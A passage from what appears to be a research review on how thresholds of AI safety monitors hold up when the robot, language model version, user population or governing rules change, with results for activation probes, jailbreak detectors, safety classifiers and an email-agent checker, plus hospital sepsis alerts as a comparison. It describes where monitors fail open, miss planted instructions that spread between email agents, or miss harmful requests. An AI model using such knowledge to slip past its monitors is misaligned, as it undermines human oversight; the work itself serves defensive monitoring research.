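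The reversal rate held up best in Gupta's comparison, probably because a robot that keeps changing direction is making little progress under any policy. Its drop in AUROC from 0.93 to 0.79 still matters. If the scores for successes and failures were normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with a 10% false-positive rate would catch 79% of failures at the first AUROC and 44% at the second. Gupta also calculated the rate over whole episodes, so it may partly reflect changes of direction after the robot had already failed.

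A signal that ranks episodes well on two robots can still need a different threshold on each. Suppose a joint on each robot changes direction once a second. If the first robot's controller sends 10 commands a second, the joint reverses at 10% of steps. If the second's sends 50, the same motion produces reversals at 2% of steps. A threshold of 5% would flag the first robot and pass the second.

Idle joints can also raise the reversal rate. If one arm of a two-armed robot holds still while its commands jitter randomly around zero, its joints reverse at about half of all steps. That alone gives the whole robot a reversal rate of about 25%.

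Average jerk can differ greatly across policies and tasks. On the block-pushing task, it was 21.6 for VQ-BeT and 8.0 for Diffusion Policy. For ACT, on a task with a different scale of movement, it was 0.054, so a jerk threshold suited to either of the other two policies would never trigger for ACT.

Dividing a signal by the robot's speed can make it more comparable. Seligmann and colleagues do this when they measure disagreement between plans, because a mismatch of one centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast sweep. Dividing by speed improved detection in their simulations, but they did not test whether one threshold would then work for several robots.

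### Moving a monitor to another robot body

None of these studies isolates the effect of changing the robot. SAFE's simulations included two robots, the Google Robot and the WidowX, but the researchers trained and tested a separate monitor on each. They say it is unclear how well a monitor would transfer from one robot to another. Jadhav and colleagues used a single arm design for all their real-world episodes. Römer and colleagues tested several robots but calibrated the monitor for each task. In Gupta's study, the robot changed only when the policy and task changed too.

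Rajaprakash and colleagues came closest to a test when they trained a monitor's network in simulation and used real episodes only to set the threshold. Its average F1 on the real arm was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a monitor trained and calibrated on a smaller set of real episodes. But the simulated and real arms were both Frankas, so the experiment changed the physics and the camera images but not the arm's design.

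A threshold that varies over time is likely to work poorly on a different arm, because it assumes that successful episodes keep roughly the same pace. Suppose a policy's plans always scatter briefly when the gripper closes, which happens at the 20th call on the first arm. The threshold will be high at that point and lower afterwards. If a slower arm closes its gripper at the 30th call, a normal grasp would set off an alarm, and a real problem at the 20th call could go unnoticed under the raised threshold.

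A direct test of whether a threshold transfers would run one policy on the same tasks with two different arms, keep the monitor and threshold unchanged, and report AUROC and the false-positive rate on the second arm. The studies above do not report such a test, so they give an operator no data to justify keeping the old threshold on a new arm.

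## Updates to the language model behind a monitor

Robot experiments rarely change one thing at a time. Language models allow cleaner tests because developers publish successive versions of a model, and a researcher can run the same prompts through each. Such tests also matter in practice, since a company may retrain or compress its model without updating the monitor's probe and threshold.

### What a probe learns from one version

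To build a probe, Shire and Kim ran 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts through a model and recorded the hidden states at one layer. In Mistral-7B, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. They averaged the lists over the tokens of a prompt and rescaled each number by its mean and standard deviation across the training prompts. The score is a weighted sum of the rescaled numbers z:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b.

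Training sets the weights to give harmful prompts high scores and harmless ones low scores. The weights define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the score measures how far a prompt lies along it. The researchers kept the layer with the best AUROC on held-out prompts, then used separate harmless prompts to set the threshold.

A probe's weights, rescaling, layer and threshold are all set using one version of the language model. After further training, the same prompt produces different hidden states. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly reuses a model's existing features but makes them activate in different contexts or at different strengths. An old probe can therefore still detect the pattern it was trained to detect, but at a strength its threshold was not set for.

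Whether an update moves the hidden states along the probe's direction matters more than how far it moves them. Shire and Kim tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the average harmless prompt had moved 29 units, measured in standard deviations of the original values, but only about 0.04 units along the probe's direction. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it had moved 51 units, with about 2 along the probe's direction towards the harmful side. In the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data. So training a model to be safer can make its monitor fail closed. The damage was largest at 25 steps and smaller at 100 and 400. However, each dataset had only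 one training run.

The direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts can also rotate. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), it turned by 30 to 35 degrees when models were distilled (trained on another model's outputs), but the old probes' AUROC changed by about 0.01. A 30-degree turn leaves 87% of the new direction's length along the old one, so an old probe can still rank prompts well. However, Shire and Kim note that at the default threshold, these probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

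Changing the prompt format can affect a monitor even if the language model's weights stay the same. Chat models expect a template that marks where the user's message begins and ends, often with a general instruction in front, and these extra tokens affect the hidden states. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to predict the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, then removed the general instruction from the prompt. The AUROC of ordinary probes fell by an average of 11 points on a 100-point scale.

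### A 1% threshold across 16 public updates

In their main experiment, Shire and Kim set a threshold for 1% false positives on one version of a model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. The first phase covered seven updates. Six went from a base model, which only continues text, to its chat version, and one went from a base model to a newer base model. They repeated two of these updates on a second dataset, which gave nine test cells. The second phase covered nine more updates, mostly from one chat model to the next or between stages of a chat model's training.

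A cell counted as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell by at least half. In the first phase, 8 of 9 cells failed closed. In the second, 2 failed closed, 1 failed open and 6 did neither. The table shows half of the 18 cells.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase** | | | |
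| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| **Second phase** | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first chat stage | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
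| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, chat | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Tulu-3-8B, first to second chat stage | 0.78 | 83% → 78% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The share of harmless prompts that the monitor would stop rose most when Mistral-7B was updated from the base to the chat model, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's multiple is slightly higher than these two figures give because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.) AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more.

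Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, because harmful prompts scored higher too. A team that tested the updated monitor only on harmful prompts would conclude that it had improved.

Four of the ten cells that failed closed did so marginally. Their false-positive rates rose by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4, and the uncertainty range includes 2. With a looser target of 5%, five cells failed closed instead of ten, which fits the earlier calculation that stricter thresholds are more fragile. But Mistral-7B's false-positive rate still rose fivefold at this target.

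### An update that halved detection

The update of Mistral's chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2 was the only case that failed open. The frozen threshold caught 36.5% of harmful prompts after the update, down from 73.8%. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate.

AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so harmful prompts still nearly always scored above harmless ones. But both groups' scores had dropped relative to the threshold, and about half of the harmful prompts that used to exceed it no longer did. An operator could easily have mistaken the fall in alarms for an improvement.

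Both versions received the prompt text in the same format, so the format can't explain the drop. Version 0.2 has new weights, represents word positions differently, and no longer limits how far back in the text each token can attend. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes, and a single case can't show how often updates make a monitor fail open.

### Why the two phases are not comparable

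The two phases differ in several ways at once, so these counts don't show that updates to chat models are safer for a monitor than the step from base to chat. In the first phase, both versions of a model received the plain prompt, while in the second, each chat model received it inside its own template. Most of the first phase used a prompt collection called Aegis 2.0, while the second used only WildGuardMix. Shire and Kim chose the second phase's updates by a rule fixed in advance, but had no such rule for the first.

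Three updates in the second phase, including both that failed closed, changed the prompt text as well as the weights. The choice of tokens also matters. The main analysis averages over all the tokens in the user's message. When Shire and Kim used only the last token of the prompt, the OLMo-2 update stayed within the twofold limits, and the Llama chat update failed open instead of closed. That analysis also chose new layers, so the change of token may not fully explain these differences. Even so, two monitors on the same model could fail in opposite directions after the same update.

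The six updates that stayed within the limits had multiples from 0.78 to 1.17. Many updates to chat models therefore do little harm to a threshold, though some users may see a larger change than the overall rate shows. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate was 1.2 times as high on ordinary harmless prompts, but 2.2 times as high on XSTest, a set of safe prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones.

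### The mean and spread of harmless scores

These failures occurred even though the updated models retained the information the probes needed. When Shire and Kim trained new probes on the updated models, AUROC was typically only 0.002 higher than with the old probes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that probes trained to recognise true statements made fewer errors on the chat versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model. The chat models therefore still represent the distinction between true and false statements, perhaps more clearly than the base model does.

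Shire and Kim explain most of the change with the two-number model introduced earlier, which shifts and rescales the old harmless scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counts how many exceed the frozen threshold. A higher mean and a wider spread reinforce each other. On the standard bell curve with a threshold of 2.33, raising the mean by 0.5 gives a false-positive rate of 3.4%, widening the spread by a factor of 1.3 gives 3.7%, and doing both gives 8%.

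They wrote down their criteria for this model before scoring the second phase, then tested it on seven layers for each of the nine updates. In 90.5% of these 63 cases, its prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the false-positive rate barely changed in most cases, and any model that predicted no change would have done well on those. Among the 22 cases where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model came that close in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that used only the mean.

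In the first phase, which had far more changed cases, the model was close in 86% of them, compared with 27% for the mean alone. Operators who correct only for a shift in the mean would therefore often leave the false-positive rate wrong. The model requires scores from the updated version, so operators can use it to explain a change but not to predict one before the update arrives.

### Checking an update without labelled prompts

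An operator can use the same two numbers to check a new version. The check runs stored harmless prompts through it and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

Here T is the frozen threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are their mean and standard deviation after it. The check flags the update if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the bell-curve example, G is about 8.

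Shire and Kim compared this with an AUROC-based rule from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. The rule flags a probe if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. The comparison covered 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase, and in about 103 of them the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
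|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 2% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two cases, although it needs labelled harmful prompts and the estimate does not. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard general test, flagged nearly all the damaging changes but also almost half of the harmless ones.

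Counting the stored prompts that exceed the old threshold works about as well as the estimate. Counting is imprecise because only about ten of the 1,000 stored prompts exceed a 1% threshold before the update, so chance can easily double or halve the count. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but assumes they follow a bell curve.

Comparing hidden states is a poor way to check whether a threshold still works after a model update. The Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 base models scored at least 0.99 at every layer on a common similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, yet the false-positive rate at the chosen layer tripled.

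Harmless prompts alone can't reveal every loss of detection, so operators who still have labelled harmful prompts from before the update can also run those through the new version. In the Mistral update that failed open, this test would have shown directly that detection had halved.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan's own experiments covered smaller changes that companies make to a model they already run. They used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four kinds of monitor, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts the model should refuse. Combining these with different layers and training samples produced 2,520 tests of a frozen probe.

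Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, hardly affected AUROC. The median loss was between 0.002 and 0.006 depending on the method, and only 1.9% of the probes lost 0.05 or more. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of probes lost that much, and 14% ended up below 0.70. The worst combination was QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model. It caused 54% of probes to lose 0.05 or more, although the same quantization without fine-tuning did little damage.

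The effect of an update also depended on what the monitor was meant to detect. Across all the updates, 57% of the personal-data probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes for prompts the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data from text, which may have disturbed the features that the personal-data probes relied on.

Small losses in AUROC can mean large losses in detection at a strict threshold. For the high-stakes monitor, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of hazardous cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

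This measure assumes that the operator has a correct threshold for the new version. Duan did not report false-positive rates at a frozen threshold, so the results do not show that a threshold still works after quantization. The median AUROC losses from quantization were small, but so was the 0.0058 loss that accompanied a fifteenfold rise in false alarms in Mistral-7B. Pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, can also make a monitor fail open. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 study in which a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts after pruning removed two of every four weights.

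The two sets of fine-tuning results also differ on how much ranking worsens. Duan's median AUROC loss after LoRA fine-tuning was 0.037, while Shire and Kim's was about 0.009. The two studies used different models, data and tasks, and Duan pooled six layers, whereas Shire and Kim's figure is for the single layer where the probe had worked best. At other layers, Shire and Kim also found larger losses, of up to 0.106, after some updates. If an operator's probe uses a poorly chosen layer, an update may therefore both move the threshold and worsen the ranking.

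Duan proposes a way to repair probes without labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fits a map that approximately converts the new hidden states back into the old ones. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, as measured by AUROC. Shire and Kim instead measured false-positive rates, testing two ways of fitting the map on 27 updates and fine-tunes. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. Resetting the threshold corrects the false-positive rate more directly.

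### Stages of training

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by training it on example conversations, then on people's preferences between answers, and often with further reinforcement learning. Several results suggest that training on example conversations changes a probe's scores the most.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an Olmo model was processing a test prompt. The best direction for the base model differed from those for the chat versions by about 44 degrees in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34 degrees in the 32-billion-parameter model. The best directions for the chat stages differed from each other by less than 4 degrees.

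Shire and Kim's results for OLMo-2 follow the same pattern. The false-positive rate rose 5.9-fold from the base model to the first chat stage, then by about 5% at each of the next two steps. The prompt format also changed at the first step, so the change in weights may not explain the whole increase. Shire and Kim also describe another anonymous 2026 study, *The Base Case*, which tracked a threshold for 5% false positives through the training stages of two models. The threshold drifted even though the rankings held up, and it drifted less when the starting point was already a chat model.

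Exempting chat models from testing on this basis would be risky, because the update that halved detection replaced one chat model with another.

### Probes that work on other models

An ordinary probe is useless on an unrelated model, because the same position in the hidden state means something different there. Bakker and Louizos confirmed this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but probes moved from one to the other performed no better than chance.

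They get around the problem by describing each prompt through its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. To process a prompt, they join the hidden states from all layers into one long list u, do the same for each anchor to get v, and compute the angle between them:

angle = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ).

With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A prompt about making a weapon might lie close to the anchors about violence in both Llama and Mistral, even though the underlying numbers have nothing in common. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run on another's. Moving the probe only requires running the new model on the anchors, without labels.

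The table compares ordinary probes, anchored probes on the model they were trained on, and anchored probes moved to another model. On prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat datasets, the probe predicts whether the model's answer is unsafe. In the maths task, it predicts from the first 128 tokens whether a solution will be correct. "Caught" is the true-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate, with correct solutions counted as positives in the maths task.

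| Probe | BeaverTails: AUROC | Caught | Toxic-chat: AUROC | Caught | Maths: AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same model | 0.965 | 86% | 0.886 | 69% | 0.779 | 41% |
| Anchored, same model | 0.949 | 82% | 0.875 | 66% | 0.818 | 49% |
| Anchored, moved to another model | 0.864 | 64% | 0.836 | 53% | 0.780 | 39% |

Bakker and Louizos report that probes moved from another model keep at least 85% of the anchored probes' above-chance AUROC, averaged within each group of tasks. The results at a 10% false-positive rate are less encouraging. On BeaverTails, replacing an ordinary probe with a moved one would mean missing about 36% of unsafe answers instead of 14%. These figures assume a threshold that gives exactly 10% false positives on the new model, so they do not show whether an old threshold would carry over.

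Results varied widely on models outside the original group. Probes for questions about general knowledge worked well on all three new models. But on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC for unsafe answers was 0.67 on Toxic-chat and 0.58 on BeaverTails, though the BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because only 1.5% of the model's answers were unsafe. For maths, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, although a probe trained directly on that model reached 0.79. An operator without labelled examples from the new model could not easily discover such a failure.

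Anchors seem more useful for updates to the same model. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. On a 100-point AUROC scale, ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points on the smaller model and 5 to 8 on the larger one. Anchored probes lost 3 to 4 points on the smaller model and about 1 point or less on the larger one.

Much of this benefit may come from combining layers. The anchored probes used six layers together, while the figures for ordinary probes are averages of separate results from the same six layers. Anchored probes that used a single layer lost 7 to 13 points on the larger model, more than ordinary probes did. A fairer comparison would also give the ordinary probe all six layers together.

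## Same model, different users and tasks

A monitor's error rates can also change when the model and the monitor stay the same. Suppose a company runs a filter for cyberattack requests on a general-purpose assistant, then sells the same assistant to a security firm. The firm's harmless prompts mention malware and stolen passwords, so they score higher than the public's prompts about recipes and homework. Real attack requests may also be rarer among the firm's staff than among the public, so a smaller share of alarms would be real. And breaking into a server may be a crime for one user and a paid job for another, so the right decision on the same request can depend on who sends it.

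A new threshold can account for different prompts and a different base rate. But if the definition of harm changes, the scores may no longer rank cases usefully.

### Real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues set detection thresholds on curated data, then tested them on real users' prompts. They used five detectors of prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and ran them on four openly available chat models. They set each threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The table shows the share of 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, that each detector then flagged.

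| False-positive rate, target 5% | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK (compares prompts with stored examples) | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Activation probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe (uses the model's gradients) | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect (uses hidden states) | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity (how unusual the text is) | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

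Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the target. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations again exceeded it.

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push a false-positive rate to about 9%, but most of the results are higher. MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not exactly.

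Part of the problem is that MTK and the probe had already used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Dolly prompts therefore scored unusually low, so the threshold set on them was too low for other prompts. An operator can avoid this by calibrating on prompts from a different source than the training data. But the perplexity detector used no such examples and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts, so the reuse of Dolly prompts can't be the whole explanation.

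The low thresholds also made detection look better than it was. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught an average of 96.5% of prompts across twelve kinds of attack. With a threshold from ToxicChat, its false-positive rate was 5.4%, close to the target, but it caught only 57%. The effect of changing a threshold also depends on the mix of attacks. For one kind, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a site that mostly faced that kind could go from almost no protection to almost complete protection with a very small change in threshold.

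### How the mix of harmless inputs sets the rate

A site's false-positive rate is a weighted average over the kinds of harmless input it receives:

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …,

where each w is the share of harmless inputs of that kind. The rates for different kinds can be far apart. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran WildGuard, an openly available safety classifier, on several sets of harmless prompts. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary instructions but 75% of prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to set off safety filters. If 1 in 100 of a site's harmless prompts resembled OR-Bench and the rest were ordinary, WildGuard would flag about 1% of them. If 1 in 10 did, it would flag almost 8%.

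A small change in the requests can matter even within a single task, such as answering email. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a program that checks replies written by AI email agents. A malicious instruction in an email can spread if an agent copies it into a reply, so DonkeyRail scores how closely a reply's wording matches earlier emails. Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and set a threshold for each model that allowed at most three alarms. None of the 192 replies raised one.

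Xiao then collected another 192 legitimate replies from each model, using differently worded requests and a different format for the earlier emails. DonkeyRail flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

The results at the default threshold suggest why. DonkeyRail flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgments but all 96 of Sol's replies to requests to quote an email or reuse a template. These were false alarms, because the users had asked for the copying. Such requests made up half of the test, so an office where they were rarer would have fewer false alarms.

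The 192 calibration replies also came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template score alike, the sample provides little more information than 24 independent cases, and zero alarms in 24 cases is compatible with a true alarm rate of up to about 12%. Sampling error could therefore explain Luna's 7.8% but not Sol's 35.9%.

The stricter, calibrated threshold also made DonkeyRail much worse at detecting planted instructions. In a separate test, 19 of Luna's replies passed on a planted instruction that two later agents then followed. DonkeyRail caught 11 of these replies at its default threshold but only one at the calibrated threshold.

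### A sepsis alert in different hospitals

Hospitals have the same problem with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and Epic recommended that the first version alert staff at a score of 6.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). At the University of Michigan, the model raised alerts for one in five hospitalised patients (MedCity News, 2021).

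Ostermayer and colleagues evaluated the same cut-off of 6 in two county emergency departments in Houston, covering 145,885 visits in 2023. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of visits. Of the patients with sepsis, 41% had an alert during their stay, but about half of those alerts came after sepsis began. The researchers calculated a sensitivity of 14.7% for alerts in the six hours before onset, but this excludes 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alert came at another time. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 10%.

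The same cut-off therefore flagged about four times as large a share of patients in Michigan as in Houston. Emergency departments see many people with minor complaints, which probably explains much of the difference.

The patients at one hospital can also change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at a cut-off of 6 before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

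Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, rather than using a fixed cut-off.

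| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

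The second version did better than the first in all four systems. At 60% sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis. But no single cut-off would give the second version the same sensitivity in every system. At a cut-off of 35, it would catch 60% of cases at MetroHealth and fewer in Michigan. Fine-tuning may have caused part of this difference, since each system was in effect running a slightly different model.

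The table also shows the effect of the base rate. MetroHealth's false-positive rate was a third of Oregon's, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The count also depends on whether it covers patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version at a cut-off of 25, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When the researchers instead counted every score above the cut-off, they found about 24 false alerts for each true one.

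Elkan's adjustment for a new base rate may not work for sepsis, because hospitals' patients can differ in more than how often they have sepsis. A study of more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the first version of the model performed worse where sepsis was more common. Those hospitals also had more patients with cancer or several illnesses, whose symptoms may be hard to tell from those of sepsis. The model can therefore be worse at ranking patients by risk where the base rate is higher, and the adjustment can't fix that.

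Researchers also disagree about which patients count as having sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's ranking, precision and warning time varied substantially with the definition.

### When the rules change

Companies that use language models in regulated work need to detect breaches of rules that differ between industries. Sadhu and colleagues tested monitors on cases from 20 areas, including data protection, health privacy, finance and platform policies.

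Their own monitor is a simple activation probe. It separately averages the hidden states for cases that comply with a rule and cases that break one, then scores a new case by its position along the line between the two averages. The researchers built a probe and set a threshold in each of 20 areas, then applied both unchanged in the other 19, giving 380 combinations.

| | Same area | Another area |
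|---|---|---|
| AUROC, average | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| False-positive rate, target 5% | 5% | median 7%, 95th percentile 26% to 31% |

Moving a threshold usually did little harm, but in about one combination in 20 the monitor flagged at least a quarter of the compliant cases. These failures were hard to predict from AUROC, which never fell below 0.79. Some of the variation is probably noise, because the smallest area had only 16 compliant test cases.

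Safety classifiers had the opposite problem and rarely reacted to breaches of data-protection law, because their developers had trained them to recognise content such as violence or abuse. Qwen3Guard caught only 8% of rule violations at its standard threshold, although it ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.91. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs of cases raised its F1 score from 0.16 to 0.77.

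The same reset raised F1 to 0.69 for WildGuard, 0.59 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.54 for the smaller Llama Guard 3. Half of the test cases were violations, so a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67, and only Qwen3Guard clearly beat that.

A more serious problem arises when two customers have different rules for the same situation, because a monitor may not use the rule it is given. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from the text, their probe's average AUROC was almost unchanged, at 0.955. The probe was detecting cases that sounded like violations without comparing them with the rule. They also tested Latent Policy Guard, a monitor designed to read the customer's rule. When they replaced a rule with one that permitted the same conduct, the monitor's verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

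To rule out shortcuts, the researchers wrote sets of two rules and two cases, where each case broke only one of the rules. For example, keeping personal data for 400 days breaks a 90-day limit but not a two-year one. Without retraining, the fast monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54, close to guessing, while a language model that reasoned step by step before answering reached 0.85 on a smaller sample. A company that moves a fast monitor to a customer with looser rules would therefore get nearly the same scores, and changing the threshold would not make the monitor apply the new rules.

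### Errors that no threshold removes

Harmful and legitimate requests can also share a subject. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested activation probes on 70 pairs of similarly phrased requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might be about adapting malware for an attack and the other about analysing it after a break-in.

For five language models, Schwarz trained the probes on broad sets of harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. AUROC was at least 0.996 on broad test data but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. With those thresholds unchanged, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

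The probe for Llama 3.1 blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests in the pairs but none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, so an ordinary check for false alarms would have missed the problem.

Schwarz then chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The probes still misclassified 32 to 46 of the 140 requests (23% to 33%), yet in 83% to 93% of pairs, the harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one.

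Both results are possible because the score depends on the topic as well as the action requested. Suppose the legitimate request in one pair scores 5 and the harmful one 6, while those in a pair on a more alarming topic score 8 and 9. A threshold below 6 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the legitimate one at 8. A threshold above 8 lets that one through but misses the harmful request at 6. A threshold between 6 and 8 blocks the legitimate request at 8 and also misses the harmful one at 6.

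More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data made different errors. At their own frozen thresholds, they blocked at most 21% of legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of harmful ones.

Training on the pairs worked much better. For the three models tested, new probes misjudged 4% to 11% of requests in held-out pairs, so the hidden states contained information that the original probes had not used. But classifiers given only the text also did well after training on pairs, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.96, so the new probes may have learned partly from how language models worded the pairs. The pairs also don't show how often such close cases occur in real traffic, so the 69% to 99% range is not a forecast for any particular site.

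Some decisions depend on facts that are not in the text. Xiao built 64 pairs of email tasks. Within each pair, the request, the stored record and the reply were identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one task and prohibited it in the other. A monitor that uses only the text gives both tasks the same score, so at any threshold it gets exactly 64 of the 128 decisions right. A program that also checked the policy got all 128 right.

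## How to recalibrate, and how much data it takes

If a monitor's scores still rank hazardous cases above harmless ones, an operator can correct its error rates by choosing a new threshold for the changed system. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect harmless cases that resemble those the monitor will see in use. Stored prompts can go through each new version of a language model, but a new camera or robot arm usually needs new recordings. The cases must not come from the monitor's training data.
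2. Score them with the settings of the live system, including its prompt template, numerical precision and image processing.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the k-th, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the target false-positive rate.
4. Count the alarms on a separate set of harmless cases.
5. Run known hazardous cases through the system and compare the share caught with the share caught before the change.

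With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, k is 991, so nine scores lie above the threshold. The calibration set would therefore give nine alarms even if it looked nothing like real traffic, which is why the fourth step needs separate cases.

### Why ranking the scores gives a guarantee

The third step is a form of split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the version for monitors, which needs only harmless cases.

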